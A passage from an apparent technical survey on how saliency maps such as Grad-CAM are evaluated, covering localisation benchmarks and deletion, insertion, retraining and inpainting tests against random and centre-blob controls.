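Choe and colleagues studied weakly supervised object localisation, in which a network learns to locate objects from class labels alone. CAM was the standard method, and five later methods tried to make its maps cover more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% over a few years.

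Choe and colleagues argued that much of this progress came from tuning. Researchers had chosen thresholds and other settings using images with known object locations, sometimes the test images themselves. To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each one 30 random settings and the same small set of annotated images for choosing among them, and scored each map at its best threshold. They tested three networks on each dataset.

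| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Network trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The OpenImages scores are PxAP as a percentage. The other scores are the percentage of images in which the box around the bright area had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The best later method improved on CAM's average by only 0.2 points. CAM scored 11.5 points higher than a blob made without a classifier. The results should also apply to Grad-CAM, because it produces the same map as CAM on networks of this kind, apart from negative values.

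On CUB, 66% of the random settings did worse than the centre map. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is because every photograph contains a bird, so a network can identify the species from small parts alone. A map that correctly marked a distinctive beak would then score lower than a blob that covered the whole bird.

Later work changed the measure but reached the same conclusion. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the study, averages box accuracy over three levels of strictness. This lowers the centre map's overall score to 50.5, compared with 61.2 for CAM, which is still the highest of the six methods, according to the table in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. On the birds, CAM's lead over the centre map shrinks to about five points. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that tuning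 on hand-drawn boxes still overstates accuracy, because the task is supposed to provide only class labels. It proposes generating approximate boxes automatically and reports that tuning on these works about as well. Tuning on class labels alone gave poor location accuracy, so the network that classifies best does not necessarily produce the maps that best fit the object.

### Polyps in colonoscopy images

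Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, ran location and deletion tests on the same maps. They trained three network designs, with three random seeds each, to recognise polyps (growths on the bowel lining), and held back 1,000 images with outlined polyps for the tests. The main results come from one EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, which they chose by its performance on separate validation images.

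For each image they drew five CAM maps and two null controls, a random map and a bell-shaped blob in the centre. They looked separately at the 172 images that the classifier scored at 0.90 or higher after temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's scores to be closer to how often it is right.

In the table, a miss means the map's brightest pixel was outside the polyp. Overlap is the IoU of the brightest 20% of pixels with the outline. The logit drop is the average fall in the polyp logit after replacing those pixels with an average colour.

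| Map | Misses, confident | Overlap, confident | Logit drop, confident | Misses, all | Overlap, all | Logit drop, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 0.219 | 0.798 | 76.4% | 0.126 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 0.169 | 0.672 | 79.6% | 0.130 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 0.202 | 0.518 | 72.2% | 0.134 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 0.350 | 1.657 | 40.2% | 0.219 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 0.452 | 1.687 | 45.4% | 0.269 | −0.192 |
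| Centre blob | 47.1% | 0.283 | – | 51.9% | 0.253 | – |
| Random map | 82.6% | 0.084 | – | 83.2% | 0.083 | – |
| Random deletion | – | – | 1.906 | – | – | 0.562 |

Grad-CAM located polyps better than the random map but no better than the centre blob. On the confident images, Grad-CAM and the blob had similar miss rates, with overlapping confidence intervals, but over all 1,000 images Grad-CAM was clearly worse. HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM missed far less often than the blob when the classifier was confident. Over all the images, HiResCAM did better than the blob at pointing but overlapped less with the outlines, so even the comparison with a null control can depend on the location measure.

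The blob missed 76.1% of small polyps and 18.5% of large ones, while HiResCAM missed fewer than 10% of each. In two external datasets, the best CAM map's average overlap was only 0.016 and 0.013 higher than the blob's.

Miss rates also varied widely across the nine trained networks. On the same 172 images, Grad-CAM's ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%. The gap between the two methods is surprising because EfficientNet-B0 normally ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM should give the same map just before the pooling. Perhaps the maps came from an earlier point in the final block, where none of the three is guaranteed to be exact, or the software handled the methods differently. Either way, the table is weak evidence about how HiResCAM and Grad-CAM compare elsewhere.

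For the deletion control, the researchers removed a random 20% of each image, the same amount they removed for the maps, and repeated this 20 times per image. Random deletion lowered the logit more than deletion guided by any of the five maps, both on the confident images and on the full set. On the confident images, there is some doubt about HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM because their confidence intervals overlap with the control's. There is little doubt over all 1,000 images, where HiResCAM's drop was just over half the control's and deleting the brightest areas of the other four maps raised the polyp logit on average. Eigen-CAM overlapped the polyps more than any other map, but deleting the area it marked still raised the logit slightly.

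No map therefore showed causal validity in this test, but the random-deletion control may have been unusually strong. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco do not say whether it removed scattered pixels or solid blocks. Deleting scattered pixels would leave specks across the whole image, and a classifier might react to those specks regardless of where in the image its evidence was.

The classifier's training also complicates the results. Of the 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, whereas all 1,000 outlined polyps were ordinary. On a separate test set, the classifier found 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were on dyed tissue where a doctor had removed a growth. It may have learned to recognise the dye or something that accompanies it, though the researchers say their data cannot establish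 which feature it used. If so, some maps that missed a polyp may have correctly marked what the classifier was using.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

CheXlocalize, a benchmark published in 2022, compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently drew their own and marked the most representative point, providing the human results for comparison. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best method, but its hit rate in the pointing game was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and its overlap was 24.0% lower. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's peak fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

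Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found a similar gap in a follow-up, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 520 findings from the benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The rate also varied widely between findings. On the DenseNet, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in X-rays from Hanoi. An enlarged heart takes up much of the middle of the image, so a central blob would probably hit it too.

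Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a well-placed map indicates a correct answer. For each finding that a network predicted, they divided the share of the map's strength inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. On the DenseNet, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false predictions. At the training hospital, the ratio scored 0.484 at separating correct predictions from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi the ratio scored 0.618, still below confidence. Grad-CAM is exact for this network's last feature maps, so averaging gradients did not cause the poor result. When the network predicts a disease that is not there, its evidence usually lies in the chest as well.

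### Why location does not settle what the classifier uses

Heat on a polyp does not show that the classifier relies on the polyp, because Eigen-CAM found polyps well on the confident images without using the class score.

The opposite mistake is to reject a map because it misses the object. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on a lake. If water is a better sign of the label "duck" than a duck's feet are, a map that scores each patch by how strongly it indicates "duck" will rank the water above the feet. They prove that no threshold can then recover the bird's outline. They suggest adding training images that show water without ducks. This would improve the location score by changing the classifier, but the original map may have been accurate for the original classifier.

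For this reason, Cai leaves IoU out of an evaluation of CAM methods, while *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports both location and deletion scores. The same caution applies to location scores on edited marketplace photographs, where the outline marks the edit.

In the 2016 pointing study, the map for a sink pointed at the tap. The study counts this as a failure because taps and sinks often appear together. But a network trained on such photographs may have learned to recognise sinks by their taps, in which case the map could be correct about what the network used. Editing the tap out of the picture and running the network again would show whether the network relied on it.

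## Masking and retraining tests against random maps

Removing a tap from a photograph convincingly takes skilled editing. An easier version of the experiment is to paint over the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and run the classifier again. Researchers can automate this for thousands of images, and the most popular measures of faithfulness work this way. But their scores mean little without a null control, because some of these measures give good scores to maps that contain no information.

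### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels or patches in the order the map ranks them, brightest first, and records the class score after each step. A good map makes the score fall quickly, so a lower average over the steps, often called the area under the deletion curve, is better. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced, for example by black or by a blurred copy of the photograph, and restores the original pixels or patches in the same order. Here a higher average is better.

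Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" probability of 0.90, and we remove the image a fifth at a time, once in the order given by a heat map and once in a random order.

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average of the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.28 |

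The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues proposed in 2016, averages the drops instead of the scores:

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ (f(x) − f(xₖ))

Here xₖ is the image after k of the K removal steps, and f can be a logit or a probability. The map's AOPC is 0.70 and the random order's is 0.62, so the map's paired advantage on this image is 0.08. The 0.70 alone would overstate the map's value, because most of it comes from removing image content in any order. AOPC also gives more weight to images the classifier was sure about, since a score of 0.90 can fall further than one of 0.30. Some studies therefore divide the drop by the original score.

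If deletion and insertion tests use the same replacement for missing pixels, restoring the top 20% of an image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 80%. An insertion test is then a deletion test that starts with the least important pixels, with the curve read backwards. A random order is still random when reversed, so a random map should get about the same average in both tests.

The two tests can still give conflicting results for a real map, because deletion is closer to a test of necessity and insertion to a test of sufficiency. In the photograph of two dogs, a map that marks only one dog therefore scores well on insertion and badly on deletion.

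### How the replacement can reverse a ranking

The effect of removing a pixel depends on what replaces it, even in a linear classifier. Suppose pixel i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Replacing that value with r lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − r).

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 4 | 2 |
| Drop when replaced with black (0) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
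| Drop when replaced with grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For the same classifier and photograph, a map that ranks the first pixel higher scores better on the deletion test than a map that ranks it lower if deleted pixels are replaced with black, but scores worse if they are replaced with grey.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. When the replacement is zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but the proof seems to contain a sign error. Their noise is never negative, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and starting with the smallest weights would keep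 the score lowest. Even with this correction, the best order still depends on the replacement.

Deep networks add a second difficulty because they may react to the hole itself, whereas a linear classifier treats a black pixel only as a low value. The masked image is out of distribution, so the "dog" score may fall because the picture is strange, whether or not the missing part was evidence for "dog". Picard and colleagues ran networks on images that contained only the replacement used to fill masked regions. For most of the replacements they tried, the networks still predicted some class with confidence. A patch that looks empty to a person can therefore count as evidence for a class.

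Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the tests with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. The rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer.

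Insertion rankings changed much less on the ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues argue that this does not make insertion the better test. They measured how unfamiliar each partly restored image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's features, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Insertion starts with the least familiar image, so maps score well if they make the image familiar again in the fewest steps. The ranking can therefore be stable whether or not the maps mark the evidence the network uses on the original photograph. Most of the deletion score comes from the early steps, when the image is still largely intact.

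Among existing replacements for masked regions, those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the logits, also pushed the images further out of distribution. Picard and colleagues therefore searched for a replacement image that brings the features entering the network's last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but the image has to be computed separately for every network. Masked regions can also be filled with generated content, though this has problems too.

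### Forty versions of one test

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show that changing the setup of the deletion test can change how it ranks the same methods. They made 40 versions of the test by combining five replacements for the removed patches, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50s that differed only in training. With each version, they ranked a random map and several pixel-scoring methods, not including Grad-CAM, on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings across the 40 versions, and removing the least important first gave 23. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) as earlier evidence that the two orders can produce conflicting rankings.

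The random map's score helps explain the disagreement. Blücher and colleagues replace image patches in random order, average the class score as they go, and use this average to measure how robust the network is to the replacement. The choice of replacement affected the average more than patch size, patch shape or the network did. The network's training also mattered. Of the two networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, only the one trained on heavily altered images kept recognising objects when plain patches covered much of the picture.

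When the average was low, the random map ranked above established methods in both removal orders. If blacking out any patch ruins the prediction, it matters little which patch a map ranks first. A low average also limits how much a good map can outperform a random one when the most important patches are removed first, since the average cannot fall below zero. If random removal leaves an average probability of 0.2, a perfect map can beat it by at most 0.2 in that order, but by up to 0.8 when the least important patches are removed first.

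Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders into one measure, the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = (average score, least important first) − (average score, most important first)

A random map has an SRG of about zero whatever the replacement, so the measure has a built-in null control. In the dog example, the map's order gave an average of 0.20. If the reverse order gave 0.45, the SRG would be 0.25. The 40 versions of the test produced only seven different rankings by SRG, which disagreed only on the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

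With 25 patches per image and one replacement for removed patches that takes little compute, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, plain gradients 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Shapley values estimated by removing patches scored 0.47. Part of the Shapley values' lead came from using the same replacement to make the map and to test it, but Shapley values made with the least suitable replacement still scored 0.40.

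Picard and colleagues dispute that SRG solves the problem. They computed it for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements and found the rankings as unstable as before. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues got consistent results because their replacements did not remove enough information. SRG corrects for the damage that random removal causes, but it cannot correct for a replacement that interacts with a particular map, as black and grey did in the two-pixel example.

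### Maps with nothing in them

Average Drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced with Grad-CAM++, does without a ranking. It multiplies the photograph by the map H, so that bright areas stay visible and dark areas fade, and measures the share of the class score that is lost:

AD = max(0, f(x) − f(x ⊙ H)) / f(x)

If the "dog" probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the Average Drop is 20%. Lower scores are better, but a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect zero because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

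*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny). Alongside maps from methods such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, it used three maps that don't depend on the image. The first had a random value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The second was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which stop the usual rescaling from changing the map. The third was 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0.

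The half-valued map did about as well as the real maps on Average Drop. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only weakens it, and a network can usually still recognise the subject. The same map also did well on ADCC, a combined score that other researchers had designed to catch this sort of failure. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

- Coherency, the correlation between the map and a new map drawn for the masked image
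- One minus Complexity, where Complexity is the map's average brightness
- One minus Average Drop

The half-valued map is the same for every image, so its Coherency is 1. Its Complexity is 0.5. If its Average Drop were 10%, its ADCC would be

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.73

The formula penalises the map of ones because that map's Complexity is almost 1. A uniform map of intermediate brightness avoids this penalty because it hides little of the image and has a lower Complexity.

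Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD (remove and debias), an existing test that fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels from two copies of the image, starting with the least important in one and the most important in the other, and averages the difference between their scores. It is close to SRG with one replacement and four steps. A uniform map does not rank pixels meaningfully, so both scores fall about equally and ROAD is near zero.

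The new combined score, ARCC, is the harmonic mean of ROAD, Coherency and one minus Complexity, so it is small when any of the three is small. If the half-valued map had a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06. On the ImageNet photographs, all three empty maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC, and the real maps scored high.

When a map does worse than random, its ROAD score is negative and the ARCC formula can give misleading results. With a Coherency of 1, a Complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.5, the formula gives 3, although a perfect map should score 1. Software that computes ARCC has to handle negative ROAD scores separately.

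ROAD's built-in control also covers only random and uniform maps. A central blob would probably get a positive ROAD score on ordinary photographs, because removing the middle usually does more damage than removing the edges. Domeniconi and colleagues did not test a blob or an edge map, so a good ROAD score could mean only that a map favours the centre.

### Do the better measures pick the better maps?

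As a harder test than rejecting an empty map, Domeniconi and colleagues checked whether the measures could separate good maps from mediocre ones. They made images in which they knew where the evidence was, placing filled or outlined circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help with classification. The four networks classified about 99% of the images correctly.

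Domeniconi and colleagues then used ten attribution methods to make maps and compared each map with the true outline of the shape. ARCC agreed best with this comparison and Average Drop worst. When they repeated the analysis on FunnyBirds, the computer-drawn birds with removable parts, Average Drop again came last, but ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

This is good evidence against Average Drop. It is weaker evidence that ARCC improves on ROAD, because the shapes were often very small. ARCC's Complexity term gives higher scores to compact maps, which are more likely to resemble small shapes. ARCC had no clear lead on the FunnyBirds score, which depends partly on removing parts and running the network again.

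The preference for compact maps is also questionable. Domeniconi and colleagues raised each value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens faint regions (0.1 becomes 0.75) without changing the order of the values. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They count this sensitivity as an advantage of ARCC, but causal validity concerns which regions a map ranks highest, and the two maps rank every region identically. The second map is harder to read, which is a fair reason to prefer the first. But if a classifier does use evidence from the whole image, ARCC will penalise a map that shows this.

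Even with ARCC, the best method depended on the network. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image, had the highest score of the ten methods on VGG11 (0.54) and the lowest on Swin-Tiny (0.07). The CAM methods were at some disadvantage because they used the shallowest stage of each network, where their maps tend to be noisy.

### Grad-CAM maps against random ones

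CAM maps have outperformed random removal in some direct comparisons but not in others. Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order on the sign-language classifier. On the polyp images, random deletion lowered the logit more than deletion guided by any of the five CAM maps. In a later test on edited marketplace photographs, no Grad-CAM variant beat a random map. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024) also reports cases where random masks outperformed established attribution methods.

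Results can conflict even for the same maps. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.932 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.925 | 0.340 |
| Random order | 0.902 | 0.225 |

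Both methods did better than the random order on insertion, by 0.030 and 0.023, but worse than it on deletion, by 0.131 and 0.115. Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to the leaf filling most of the frame. The signs of disease are spread across the leaf, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. They conclude that insertion and Average Drop are the more informative tests for such images.

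Their explanation is plausible, but the random order's scores suggest another cause. If both tests had used the same replacement, the random order should have averaged about the same in each, yet it scored 0.902 on insertion and 0.225 on deletion. Insertion started from a blurred photograph, so deletion probably used a harsher replacement, such as black.

In a separate test, the network tolerated blur better than noise, which fits this reading. It was still more than 90% accurate at the fourth of five levels of blur, but with added noise its accuracy fell to 67% at the third level and 20% at the fifth. The random order may therefore have done better on the deletion test because scattered specks resemble noise, and the same problem may have affected the polyp test. A fairer control would shuffle the cells of the Grad-CAM grid before enlarging it, so that both maps remove pieces of similar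 size.

The insertion result supports Grad-CAM only modestly. With the blurred photograph, the random order already averaged 0.902 out of a possible 1, which left little room for improvement. Grad-CAM closed about a third of that gap. The photographs also have a plain background, so a map can restore useful pixels early just by highlighting the leaf. A central blob might do as well, and comparing the two would show whether Grad-CAM adds anything beyond the position of the leaf.

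Grad-CAM scored 41.5% on Average Drop, and Grad-CAM++ scored 61.6%. Mandal and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful on their network. But they also describe Grad-CAM's maps as broader, and a broader map hides less of the photograph, so the difference in scores may mostly reflect the size of the bright area.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar images, though it takes more computation. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, including the training images, and then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy is lower than after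 random removal, the pixels ranked highest by the map contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular attribution methods did no better than random.

ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain, which weakens this often-cited evidence against heat maps. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs by their heads and a map marks the heads correctly. Once the heads are removed, a new network can learn to use legs and fur, and its accuracy may stay high. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that was right about the original classifier. Blücher and colleagues also point out that the outline of a removed region can reveal what was there, so a new network could learn to recognise a dog from the shape of the hole.

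In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced the poor results and looked for the cause. (This Cai is not the researcher who proposed ShapleyCAM.) They trained networks on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs, then removed 90% of each image in the order given by plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal.

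Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR unrealistically assumes that almost no useful information remains once the most important pixels are removed. A network doesn't have to use everything in the image that could identify the class, so even if a map accurately shows the evidence the network used, removing those pixels can leave a lot of useful information.

They trace much of the distortion to the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes pixels with negative scores last, and those pixels often lie on the object. Suppose a patch of fur raises the "dog" logit by 1 and the "wolf" logit by 3.

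| | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Lorry logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fur | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.965 |
| With the fur | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.876 |

The fur is evidence for "dog", but it lowers the probability of "dog" because it is stronger evidence for "wolf". A map that explains the probability should therefore give the fur a negative score. ROAR then removes the head and legs but leaves the fur, and the new network can learn to recognise dogs by fur. The accuracy stays high, so the map does badly on the test even though its score for the fur was correct.

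One remedy is to remove the pixels with the largest absolute scores. In a comparison using Integrated Gradients, the retrained network was then 6% less accurate than after random removal, as one would expect from an informative map. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the rest and retraining, so that higher accuracy indicates a better map. Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets under this test, whereas under ROAR it had ranged from best to worst of the three methods.

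They also propose freezing every layer except the classification head and adapting that head to the altered images, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It is also a closer test of what the original network uses, because the layers that extract features do not change.

Cai and colleagues tested two networks trained on ImageNet. They compared accuracy after keeping the highest-ranked pixels with accuracy after removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, which would be about zero for a random map.

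| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Several methods do much better than random here, so the 2019 results do not show that attribution maps in general are uninformative. But those results still hold in part, because plain gradients were close to random on the ResNet-50 and worse than random on the transformer. They also scored slightly below zero on both sets of small photographs.

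Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the score may have levelled off along a long stretch of the path, or that effects cancel along the way. They illustrate cancellation with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². The two inputs are equal all along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient is zero and neither input gets any credit, even though setting just one of them to zero at (1, 1) would change the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the path breaks the cancellation, which may be why the smoothed version did so well on both networks.

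The case for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to perform best on theoretical grounds, and they count that result as evidence that the tests work. The tests also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses to compute its scores, which gives it an advantage over methods without a baseline. Tests that keep pixels measure whether those pixels are sufficient, while ROAR came closer to measuring whether they are necessary, so a method can rank higher on the new tests without producing better maps.

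None of these retraining experiments included Grad-CAM, and the argument about signs only partly applies to it. Grad-CAM normally explains the logit, so the fur in the example could keep a positive score and ROAR could remove it. But a researcher would have to use the Grad-CAM map from before the ReLU to rank regions by their absolute scores.

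## Tests that fill masked regions with generated content

When a deletion test blacks out or blurs a region, the class score may fall only because the picture looks strange. To avoid this, researchers use inpainting, in which an image generator fills the region with something plausible based on the rest of the photograph, such as more lawn where a dog's head was. If the "dog" score then falls, the loss of the head is the more likely cause.

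This reasoning holds only if the fill adds no evidence for or against "dog". *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) warned that the common ways of removing evidence also introduce new evidence. For example, filling a masked region with green may suggest grass and raise the score of an animal that often appears with it, such as a giraffe. A generated fill looks more natural than a green patch, but its content can also affect the score.

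### From making maps to testing them

Researchers first used generated fill to make maps. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, treated a masked region R as unknown and averaged the classifier's output over the content that could plausibly have been there:

p(c | x₋R) = E[p(c | x₋R, x̂_R)], with x̂_R drawn from G(· | x₋R)

Here c is the class, x₋R is the visible part of the photograph, G is the generator, x̂_R is one of its fills, and E is the average over fills. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the generator fills in everything else.

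Chang and colleagues then used the same kind of fill to compare maps. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, they replaced pixels in the order of each map's ranking and counted how many replacements were needed to lower the class score by a given fraction. FIDO's maps needed the fewest replacements when FIDO used the same generator as the test. They acknowledge that sharing a generator may have helped, but FIDO with either of two other context-based fills also did better than maps made with blur or random colours.

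Grad-CAM was not in this comparison, but it was in another of their tests, which crops the photograph to the tightest box around the map's bright area. Small crops that the classifier still recognises get lower, and therefore better, scores. Grad-CAM scored 0.433, slightly worse than a centred box covering half of every image (0.414), while FIDO scored −0.021.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added an inpainter to three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME. To test how well different fills remove an object, they replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs with the fills and ran a classifier on the results.

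| What replaced the bird | Share still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. Noise would be even better by that standard, although it leaves a bird-shaped patch of static. Low accuracy shows that the classifier no longer recognises the bird, but this could be because the bird is missing or because the image looks odd.

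The results for areas outside the object better separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of the fill itself. A grey square placed outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while a generated fill in the same places changed it by 0.04. Some of the background may be real evidence, but the larger change with grey suggests that the classifier also reacted to the square itself. Similarly, the classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's partly greyed-out images as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom, whatever the photograph showed. With generated fill, the labels were spread almost evenly.

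The maps made with generated fill also did better on a standard deletion test, which replaced pixels with a constant value. On ImageNet, generated fill improved occlusion's score from 0.200 to 0.177 and LIME's from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better). A random map scored 0.208. On photographs of scenes, occlusion with grey squares scored 0.256, worse than the random map's 0.215, but with generated fill it scored 0.194. The test did not use the inpainter, so these gains cannot come from the maps and the test sharing a generator.

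### Filling towards the second-ranked class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use inpainting only to evaluate maps. In their test, stratified inpainting, they try to change the classifier's top-ranked class to its second-ranked class. For a photograph that the classifier ranks as "dog" first and "wolf" second, the test works as follows.

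1. Check that the generator can draw wolves. Cohen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, make 20 pictures of each class, and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for the transformer ViT-B/16. An image enters the test only if its second-ranked class is on the list.
2. Reduce the dog map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because the generator handles scattered single pixels badly.
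3. Mask the top 10% of patches and have the generator fill them, with "wolf" as the prompt.
4. Run the classifier again. If it now ranks "wolf" first, the map scores a weight w between 0 and 1. Otherwise the map scores 0.
5. Repeat with larger masks, up to 50% of the image, and average the scores over all images at each size.

The masks stop at 50% because with larger holes the generator often adds another object. Requiring a change to "wolf" excludes the odd labels that damaged pictures can produce, such as "fountain". The older tests in the comparison counted any change of class as a success.

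Cohen and colleagues compared their test, stratified inpainting, with three older ones, which deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour. They used ResNet-50, VGG, an AlexNet trained to tell cats from dogs, and ViT-B/16. On all three convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while stratified inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the network's layers. They suggest that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its bright pixels are scattered across the image, and deleting them disrupts the whole picture.

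They also measured how clearly each test separated real methods from a random map. They rescaled each test's scores to a common range and took the distance between the real methods' average and the random map's score.

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

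On the transformer, stratified inpainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and average colour, while deletion scored 0.19. Because of the rescaling, these scores don't show how large the original gaps were. For example, a random map at 0.30 and two real methods at 0.31 and 0.32 would produce the same distance as scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70.

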